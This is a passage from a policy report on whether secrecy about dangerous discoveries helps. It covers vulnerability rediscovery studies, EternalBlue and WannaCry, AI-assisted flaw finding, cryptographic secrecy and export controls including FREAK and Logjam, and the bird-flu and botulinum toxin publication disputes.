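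*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added the Firefox browser and found that both became more secure with age. It also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argued from the theory of computing that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities is not small, and that organisations should concentrate on fast patching and resilient systems. The finding about developers helps to reconcile the two papers, because an old program that nobody alters can slowly run out of flaws while programmers elsewhere add new ones.

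### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Two studies in 2017 measured rediscovery more directly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart's study for the research institute RAND, examined a rare private collection of more than 200 zero-days and the code to exploit them, and checked how many had since become public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of an outsider independently finding and revealing a given flaw was under 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% in a year. The average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years. A government might conclude from these figures that its secrets were fairly safe from discovery.

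Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher numbers from a different source. They collected more than 2,600 records of flaws that people had reported to the developers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, and counted how many flaws a second, independent party had also reported. The first version, published in July 2017, put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, according to CyberScoop. The researchers then found that some of the apparent duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice. Their corrected rate, in October, was 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL's rate was lower than Chrome's, but it was based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws.

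Treating each of these results as a constant rate allows a comparison with the break-even rate of about 1.7% a month in the invented example. If a fraction q of flaws is rediscovered in a year, the monthly rate is −ln(1 − q)/12.

| Measurement | Rediscovered in a year | Monthly rate | Still secret after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 5.7% | 0.5% | 89% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 1.0% | 80% |
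| Herr and colleagues, all products | 12.7% | 1.1% | 76% |
| Herr and colleagues, first version | 15–20% | 1.4–1.9% | 72–64% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 2.1% | 61% |
| Break-even in the invented example | 18.4% | 1.7% | 67% |

On this reading, withholding does less harm than publishing for most of the products, but more for Android. However, the break-even rate applies to each of ten attackers separately, while the studies count a rediscovery by anyone. Unless the first attacker to find the flaw passes it to the others, each attacker's rediscovery rate is lower than the table suggests, which strengthens the case for withholding.

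The comparison also has a weakness in the opposite direction. Herr and colleagues could observe a duplicate only between the first report and the public patch, often much less than a year, because nobody has a reason to report a flaw again once it is patched. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened in the first month. More than 6% of all the Chrome flaws and 13% of the Android ones were therefore rediscovered within a month, well above break-even. A constant yearly rate understates this early risk. Someone who has just found a flaw with a popular tool should expect others to find it soon, while someone who has kept a flaw secret for a year has some reason to think it is hard to find.

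The two studies differ mainly because they observed different people. The owners of RAND's collection wanted working attacks that would last, while people who report flaws to Google often want a reward or a quick repair. Flashpoint, a security company, quoted RAND's suggestion that the two groups look for different flaws. It also doubted that the researchers could know when a second person had found each flaw. Bounties attract many people to search Chrome and Android for flaws, which raises the number of duplicates. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, found that the kind of flaw also matters.

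Neither study measured how often a hostile government or criminal gang finds a flaw that someone else is keeping secret. This is the most important rate, but such groups don't report the flaws they find. Apple, Microsoft and Cisco also declined to give Herr and colleagues their records, so the studies provide little evidence about the Windows flaws that intelligence agencies value highly.

### EternalBlue

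The best-known withheld flaw was in the Windows service that lets computers share files over a network. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote code called EternalBlue that used the flaw to take over a machine remotely, without the user clicking on anything. The NSA kept the flaw from Microsoft for more than five years, according to a 2017 *Washington Post* report.

Intelligence agencies keep flaws secret because they need ways into foreign computers, and Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* assumes that any modern service has this need. The US government decides which flaws to keep through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies weigh a flaw's usefulness against the danger to Americans if someone else finds it. The White House published the rules in November 2017, after the damage caused by EternalBlue. Under these rules, departments such as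 Commerce and the Treasury take part alongside the intelligence agencies, and the group must reconsider each retained flaw every year. The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed 91% of the flaws that passed through its own review. That percentage doesn't measure severity, and one flaw like EternalBlue can matter more than hundreds of others.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. The agency warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a self-spreading program that used EternalBlue to get into computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 hospital and other health service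 trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that about 19,000 appointments were cancelled. NotPetya, which followed in June, used EternalBlue too, but it also stole passwords, which let it spread to computers that had the patch. The White House estimated the worldwide damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

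Rediscovery rates could not have predicted this, because nobody had to find the flaw again. Herr and colleagues looked for rediscovery among the leaked tools and found that outsiders had already caught attackers using one of five serious flaws. They advised scepticism about the resulting 20% rate, because nobody outside the agency knows how many flaws it holds. Attackers can also learn of a secret from its use. In 2019 Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and may have copied them from an attack it observed. An agency estimating how long a secret will last therefore has to account for theft and exposure through use as well as rediscovery.

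Earlier disclosure would probably have reduced the damage from WannaCry, even though most victims hadn't installed the patch Microsoft had released two months before the attack. A defender of the NSA could say that slow patching caused the disaster and would have caused one whenever the flaw became public. But if Microsoft had learned of the flaw years earlier, far more machines would have been patched by 2017, and criminals would have had to write their own attack code from the patch instead of using the working code that leaked.

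The private warning to the vendor came late but still helped, because it led to coordinated disclosure a month before the leak. Without it, no computers would have been patched against the flaw when WannaCry struck. The intelligence gained in those five years may have been worth a great deal, but its value is secret. The hospitals and shipping companies harmed by the leak had no part in the decision to withhold the flaw, and they cannot check whether the intelligence was worth the damage.

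### What AI has changed

These studies date from a time when people found flaws and wrote attacks with the help of simple tools. In late 2026, OpenAI's two Astra models did original security research to break into AISI's Zero Energy network, cheaply and without human help. No model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended test network until April of that year.

Cheaper searching brings in more searchers, and AI could also increase rediscovery by making people search alike. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. Two parties using the same fuzzer can find the same flaw, and attackers are likely to have any tool that is widely available. A large share of the world's security researchers, and some of its criminals, now use the same few leading AI models. OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws in code, independently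 identified vulnerable patterns matching four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed in one release. This is only one case, so it can't establish a rate, but the overlap is far higher than any reported in the 2017 studies.

Nobody has yet measured how much AI raises the rate of rediscovery in general. In the invented example, withholding a flaw would become more harmful than publishing it if RAND's rate rose only about three and a half times. If the overall rate of 1.1% a month rose fivefold, the chance of a flaw staying secret for two years would fall from 76% to about 27%, and the expected harm from withholding it would reach $4.4 million, more than twice the harm from publishing.

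Publishing has become more dangerous too, because AI shortens the time between a patch and an attack. A patch reveals which lines of code were wrong. Project Zero had already seen attackers reconstruct the details of a flaw from its patch, even when the vendor and the finder tried to withhold them. Defenders seldom have the resources for that much analysis. In open-source projects, anyone can also see a repair in the code before most users can install it. AI models that can read code and write attacks make it easy for people who lacked the skill to exploit a patch to do so, which also weakens Project Zero's argument that only highly skilled attackers benefit from its reports.

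Because both extremes do more harm, coordinated disclosure looks better by comparison, provided the flaw stays secret until a fix is ready. In October 2026, word of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, leaked before fixes were out. Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes a widespread fear that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own websites.

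By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Five days is too short to tell whether this was because site owners patched quickly, because closing sites gave them time, or because the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared.

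The PHP case suggests that announcing a flaw while withholding the details is riskier than it was in 2025, when Willis could reasonably treat such an announcement as harmless. Attackers can now use a rumour that a particular program has a critical flaw to decide where to point their models. But the PHP rumour also let the BBC and Wikimedia protect themselves. Project Zero still announces flaws this way, including those found by Big Sleep, Google's own AI system for finding flaws, and still gives vendors 90 days to fix them.

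A shorter disclosure deadline would make sense if flaws are rediscovered quickly, and AI can help vendors meet it by writing and testing patches. AI helps less with installing them. Phone makers still have to wait for chip makers, and a hospital may have to take equipment out of use to update it. Project Zero allows 30 days for installation, but WannaCry's victims had not finished installing the patch after 59 days.

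## What did secrecy and export controls achieve in cryptography?

Software flaws are small secrets that many people search for. Cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them, lets us examine what happens when larger discoveries are kept secret. Until the 1970s, military and intelligence agencies did nearly all the work in the field. Enough of their secrets have since come out that we can compare when the agencies made a discovery with when outsiders made it again.

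### Two discoveries made twice

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand, often by sending a courier. Public-key encryption removes that step. Each person has two keys, one published and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

The best-known method, RSA, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11. The recipient publishes the product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets back 4 as the remainder. Only someone who knows the two primes can work out the exponent 7. Anybody can split 33 into 3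 and 11, but with primes hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer would take longer than anyone could wait.

Three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, were the first to discover public-key cryptography. James Ellis proposed the idea, Clifford Cocks found a variant of RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found a related way for two strangers to agree on a key. The publisher O'Reilly dates their first internal reports to 1970, 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept the work within the intelligence world. In 1976 two American academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea and the same method Williamson had found, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon followed with RSA. GCHQ acknowledged its part only in December 1997, when it put the first of six old papers online. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie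 accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel.

The secret therefore lasted about three years from Cocks's working method to Diffie and Hellman's paper, or six from Ellis's proposal. GCHQ then kept quiet about its work for another 21 years, even though the idea had been published. Outsiders also saw more in the idea than its first inventors had. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, because people who protect military messages do not have the problems of strangers doing business.

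Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes, stayed secret for much longer. Its most famous target is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM developed and the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key and looks up the results in eight tables. An attacker can't follow one message far through the rounds, because unknown key bits affect every lookup.

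The trick is to follow two messages at once. DES combines message and key with an operation, written ⊕, that flips a message bit wherever the key bit is 1. If messages a and b meet the same key k, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

Because the key cancels out, the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key. The tables turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than chance would. For one input difference, a single output difference appears in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, when the average is 2. The attacker chains likely differences from round to round and encrypts a vast number of pairs until some fit the expected pattern. Those pairs reveal bits of the key.

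*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that IBM's designers knew all this by 1974. They chose the tables so that no output difference could appear in more than 8 of the 32 pairs. IBM published the whole algorithm but, after talks with the NSA, left out the reasons for its design. Publishing them would have disclosed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

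Outsiders caught up around 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) showed how to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full 16-round version held up. Biham and Shamir later estimated that to break it, an attacker would have to get the victim's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing.

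These 16 years are among the stronger cases for withholding research. IBM built the repair into the standard without describing the flaw, which protected DES users against an attack they did not know about but left other people unprotected. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, and researchers used differential methods against an early version in 1988 and a stronger one in 1990. The NSA presumably saw a weak foreign cipher as a benefit of secrecy, but FEAL's users would not have.

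IBM's silence also led many people to suspect a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read messages. For 16 years, outsiders could not be sure whether IBM was hiding a strength or a weakness. Coppersmith, who had helped to design DES, wrote his account partly to end that rumour. The tables' strong resistance to the published attack supports what he wrote.

Two cases are too few to establish a rate. They also make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because the comparison leaves out discoveries that agencies still keep secret or have never admitted to. RAND's estimate of 6.9 years for an average zero-day exploit falls between the two gaps. These secrets probably lasted longer because few people were looking for the same discoveries. Even in 1982, the public field had only a few dozen researchers.

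### Asking researchers to wait

The NSA reads other governments' messages as well as protecting American ones, so public research on encryption alarmed it. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes what happened in 1977 when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, was preparing a symposium with several papers on new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer wrote a letter warning that the talks might violate the Arms Export Control Act. He gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The society went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would back them in court. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer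 had acted on his own initiative.

In October 1977, George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered him to keep its principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, end date or means of appeal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

In 1980, Inman argued for restraint in two letters to the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research. The NSA had read grant proposals from Adleman and Rivest and decided that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. According to Wallerstein, the government had three fears: that other countries would adopt codes the NSA could not break, that they would notice weaknesses in the codes they already had, and that published work would expose American codes. The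 last fear was stronger because encryption machines stay in service for decades. Some of those in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on equipment meant to last until 2030. A clever paper could make all of it obsolete overnight, and replacing it would take years, so on Shevlane and Dafoe's test this was a flaw that was slow to fix. The government also recognised that businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, and that too much secrecy would deprive them of it.

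The foundation funded both researchers anyway. It required Adleman to show it any potentially classifiable results first and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to that wording and negotiated its own.

Meanwhile a committee of nine, including the NSA's general counsel, looked for a general way to handle cryptography papers. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed that authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted, and authors who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors would not have to take part or make the changes. Davida, the only dissenter, feared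 that a voluntary scheme would be the first step toward a compulsory one.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the NSA's voluntary prepublication review. The NSA objected to two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The review put little burden on research, but this record does not show that it prevented any harm, because authors could decline to submit sensitive results. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published while its reviewers were still reading it. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law-review article, judges the scheme a failure and argues for legislation. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, see the scheme as all that was left of a failed attempt to control cryptography as tightly as atomic energy.

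Voluntary restraint also requires people to know what to avoid. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which areas to stay out of, but its staff would not say, presumably because a list would have drawn attention to those areas. Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography produced fewer than 100 papers a year, few of them troublesome, and the agency reading them understood the subject as well as anyone.

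### Forty bits

After failing to control cryptography research, the US government restricted exports of encryption products. American law classed encryption as a munition, so a company that wanted to sell it abroad generally needed a State Department licence naming the customer. In 1992 the software industry won a faster export process for mass-market programs if their secret keys were no longer than 40 bits and the public keys used to exchange them were no longer than 512 bits.

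A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each further bit doubles the work of trying them all. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study for Congress, reports that a French researcher found such a key in eight days in 1995, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, and that an MIT student did the same in January 1996 with a single $83,000 machine. That machine could have tried every key in 15 days. At that speed, finding a 56-bit key, the length used in DES, would have taken up to 2,700 years. The council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

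The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to see and influence what companies were building. Senior intelligence officials accepted that strong encryption would eventually spread. They also had reason to dislike weak encryption. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording, so if enough people encrypt their messages, even badly, the equipment can no longer pick out the ones worth recording.

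The council concluded that the controls had delayed the spread of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered ordinary software with encryption built in. Critics cited a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but most were separate security programs, which are inconvenient to use, and the council found elementary mistakes in several foreign ones. It is uncertain how much of the delay came from the controls, because few Americans used encryption either, though they were free to. The controls also missed some of the most important targets. Major powers wrote their own codes, and the states that most worried the US government were the least likely to hesitate to pirate software.

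Much of the harm from export controls fell on Americans. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption, but the version it offered for download had weak encryption because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the downloaded version. Other companies sold one product with weak encryption everywhere to avoid maintaining two. The controls even weakened security features that the government was willing to let companies export. Most sites offering Kerberos, a program that checks users' identities, removed all the encryption code for fear of breaking the rules, although the identity checks depended on that code. Nobody could reliably estimate the lost sales, and the council's estimates of the affected market differed by a factor of more than 100.

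### Is source code speech?

The export rules also affected researchers, because the rules covered information about encryption as well as products. In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the State Department an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that Bernstein needed a licence to publish the program, the instructions or the academic paper. It dropped its claim over the paper in 1995, after Bernstein sued.

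A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. The government argued that it was regulating the function of source code, which a computer can run, rather than the ideas it expresses. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) answered that cryptographers write source code to explain ideas to one another precisely, much as economists draw graphs, and that speech does not lose its protection because it has a practical use. She added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to require a license to speak.

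The court objected to this form of review before publication because officials had unlimited discretion, the 90-day limit on decisions disappeared if they referred a case to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a judge. It did not rule out every form of such review. The rules also required a licence to export source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. MIT Press had already exploited this difference by printing the code of PGP, a strong email encryption program, in a typeface that computers could easily scan.

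The judgment never became settled precedent because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed the rules and had the case declared moot. By then it was already relaxing its controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the president moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996, and the administration relaxed controls on 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999, it announced that companies would be able to export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

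Diffie and Landau attribute the reversal mainly to the internet, which created demand for encryption that the government could not ignore, and to open-source software, which has no single manufacturer to license. European governments, angry at reports of American eavesdropping, were also dropping their own controls. Even so, Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, think it worked for forty of its fifty years. When a senator called for new controls after the attacks of September 2001, neither the administration nor the rest of Congress supported the idea.

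### The weak ciphers come back

The export rules of the 1990s shaped the software that protects web traffic. A browser and a server begin a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher, and the protocol's designers included weak "export-grade" ciphers so that American products could communicate with foreign ones. Many servers still accepted these ciphers 15 years after the law stopped requiring them.

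In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. The attacker sits on the network between browser and server and changes the browser's request for normal RSA into a request for the export version. The server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject a weak key it didn't request, but many browsers had a bug that made them accept it. An attacker who can split that key into its two primes can then read or alter the whole connection.

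By 2015, breaking a 512-bit key cost about $100 in rented computing. Servers usually made one such key and kept it until their next restart, so breaking one key could compromise many connections. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers demonstrated this on the NSA's website, where they could insert content of their choice but gained no access to the agency's network.

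Logjam, which researchers published that May, does the same to Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on a key. That method relies on a large prime number, and the export version used a prime of only 512 bits. About a week of computation on one prime lets an attacker break each connection that uses it in under a minute, and one prime served 80% of the vulnerable web servers. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to count the servers open to FREAK, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) did so for Logjam:

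| Servers | Open to FREAK | Open to Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Top million web domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Secure web servers that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | Not reported |
| Mail servers (SMTP) | Not reported | 14.8% |

These are counts of servers that attackers could have exploited, not of attacks, and a FREAK attack also needed a browser with the bug. Nobody knows how many people, if any, lost data this way. The export rules were only one cause, since programmers wrote the bug and server owners left an obsolete option switched on. But Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, argues that FREAK would never have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers wrote the protocol.

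The original policy was meant to expose foreign users to the NSA, and it did. Two decades later, it exposed both Americans and foreigners to anyone with $100 and a position on the right network. An official considering the 40-bit limit in 1992 could hardly have taken that later risk into account.

After the researchers published FREAK, the share of trusted servers vulnerable to it fell from 36.7% to 6.5% in a week, and to 1.8% by March 2016. Owners only had to turn off a feature they didn't need. Repairs were slower for DROWN, a third attack on export ciphers, which was disclosed that month. It threatened 33% of all secure web servers on the day of disclosure and still threatened 28% almost four weeks later.

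### Controls on attack tools

Governments later tried to control exports of hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member countries agree on a common list of sensitive goods but each apply it in their own way. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The term covered software that evades a computer's defences to take data or make the machine follow outside instructions. The controls applied to the systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

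Defensive researchers use much of the same technology. To convince a vendor that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to show how to exploit it, and if the vendor is in another country, that explanation could count as an export. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, researchers and companies protested that they might need a licence to report a flaw abroad, or to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Licensing would have delayed coordinated disclosure without slowing attackers, who would have ignored the rule.

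The department did not adopt the proposal, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response. The exemptions depend on the sender's purpose because code that demonstrates a flaw to a software vendor can be identical to code that a spyware company would sell.

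## What did oversight of dangerous pathogen research change?

Unlike a software flaw or a mathematical idea, research on pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease) can do harm even if nobody uses the results, because a dangerous organism could escape from the laboratory by accident. Keeping the results secret would not prevent such an escape. This is one reason an American dispute about whether to publish two papers became a dispute about whether to allow the experiments.

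### Making a pathogen worse in order to study it

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism to give it a new ability. Much of this work is harmless, but some experiments are controversial because they might make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or resist vaccines and drugs.

Scientists who defend such experiments say the work could show which genetic changes would let an animal virus spread among people. Health officials could then watch for those changes in wild strains, and vaccine makers could start work before an outbreak. Critics answer that a laboratory may create a pandemic virus that nature would never have produced.

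The dispute centred on H5N1, a bird flu that occasionally infects people. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), which reviews the case, cites World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. The true death rate may be lower than 53%, since doctors are more likely to test people who are seriously ill, but the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people with a death rate of only about 2.5%. H5N1 had not caused a pandemic because it did not spread reliably from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could.

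### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of H5N1 that was contagious among ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of experiment. The US government had paid for the work. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

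The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The board could not compel them to do so. Influenza researchers also voluntarily stopped this kind of work in January 2012 and, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, did not resume for a year.

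The board's advice depended on a trusted way to share the missing details with the health officials and influenza scientists who would still need them, but no such system existed. Somebody would have had to hold the information, decide who qualified to see it, and stop those people from passing it on. H5N1 was circulating in Asia and Egypt, so the laboratories that could most use a list of warning signs were spread across many countries.

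Export and public-records laws made it harder to share sensitive details only with selected scientists. American export rules exempt research that scientists publish openly, but details that they deliberately leave out of a paper and send privately to a foreign laboratory can lose that exemption. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to the journal. Public-records law could also make it hard for US agencies to keep the details from the public, because anyone can request documents an agency holds, and the agency needs a legal ground to refuse.

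A WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system in time, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

By then the board had learned more, and it judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. The altered viruses had also become less deadly to ferrets as they became more contagious. Still, a third of the members voted against Fouchier's paper, and the board was choosing between full publication and a system of trusted sharing that did not exist. The vote is therefore poor evidence that full publication was better than a working system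 would have been.

Secrecy also came late, because Fouchier had already described the work in public and months of argument had shown people which papers to look for. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public quarrel over whether to release a finding can draw attention to it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. They cite an older example in which countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and began to develop its own.

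No known attack has used either paper, but this is only partly reassuring, because such an attack would be rare whatever the journals did. The benefits are also hard to measure. Lewis and colleagues describe the choice as a dilemma, because publishing helps people who would misuse the work, while withholding it makes a natural outbreak harder to spot.

### A toxin that other laboratories could not study

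The same problem returned in 2013, when Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health announced that it had found a new type of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, in a sample from a sick baby. The US government kept a stock of antitoxin against the seven known types, but in Arnon's tests the existing antitoxins did not work against the new one. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that the researchers kept the gene sequence secret so that nobody could make the toxin in a laboratory before an effective antitoxin existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual rule so that they could publish without the sequence.

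Arnon at first withheld the bacterial strain from the government too. NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014) reconstructed the events from emails it obtained under California's records law. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011. In May 2012 Arnon met officials from health, defence and law-enforcement agencies, who wanted to test their vaccines and antitoxins against it. None of the officials had recommended hiding the sequence. That September, an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote that he had run out of ways to get the strain. The CDC received it in January 2014.

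University laboratories could not get the sequence either. Andreas Rummel, a researcher in Hannover, asked for it repeatedly and was told to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. He said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories to recognise the toxin in patients. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum for 30 years, doubted that the type was new but could not check. Arnon feared that a member of the public could request the sequence under the records law. His team also guarded against hackers by deleting emails and keeping the sequence off its hard drives.

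CDC scientists found the answer less than a year after they got the strain. NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reports that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice against it. A later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, adds that antitoxins neutralise the hybrid between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they do the standard toxins. Arnon may therefore have seen a weakness in the antitoxins, but he was wrong to conclude that no treatment existed.

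Arnon's team withheld the sequence because it believed there was no treatment. It also withheld the strain, which stopped other people from discovering that there was one. If the team had been right, the delay would have done more harm, because the laboratories that could have developed a new antitoxin would have started more than two years late.

The case is evidence against some kinds of redaction, but not all. The journal's editors had expected the team to share the strain and data with reputable scientists. One reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the paper had little value for medicine or defence without it. The reviewer suggested waiting a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publishing everything. This would have resembled coordinated disclosure of software flaws if the people able to develop a countermeasure had received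 the strain at the start. NPR quoted Arturo Casadevall, a member of the biosecurity board, as saying that science still had no agreed way to get sensitive findings to the people who needed them. Frontier AI developers now face the same problem with their tests of what models know about biology.

### The case for stopping earlier

Lewis and colleagues lean toward at least limited disclosure for botulinum toxin because, although an attack could be terrible, the toxin does not spread from person to person. They are more cautious about a 2001 Australian experiment in which researchers looking for a way to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about 30% of the people it infected, and people feared that somebody could similarly make smallpox resistant to vaccines.

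The Australian government decided that publication was safer, partly because another laboratory might otherwise make a more dangerous virus without realising it. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone was not enough, which encouraged work on smallpox drugs. Other scientists at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment. Lewis and colleagues consider the worst outcome here a threat to civilisation, so they think disclosure needs greater benefits to justify it.

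The case for restraint is stronger when defenses take a long time to develop. Vaccine makers, unlike programmers, have to test their product on people, manufacture it and deliver it, and the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year even with enormous effort and money. Many pathogens have no good vaccine or drug, so by Shevlane and Dafoe's test, publication helps defenders little. A virus that spreads can also do most of its damage before a defense is ready.

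Lewis and colleagues add that people should usually lean toward caution when they are unsure how dangerous a finding is, since underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. They would worry most about whatever is hardest for an attacker to obtain, because an attacker who already has everything else gains most from it. This may be a practical skill rather than a published result.

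They conclude that scientists and funders should assess foreseeable hazards before the work begins. By the time a paper reaches a journal, colleagues and reviewers already know the result, and the researchers need to publish for their careers. If nobody does the experiment, no result can leak and no new organism can escape, but nobody learns anything from it either.

### From papers to experiments

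In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy for reviewing seven kinds of experiment, but only when researchers did them on listed organisms. In February 2013 it issued two more documents, on H5N1 and on what universities should do.

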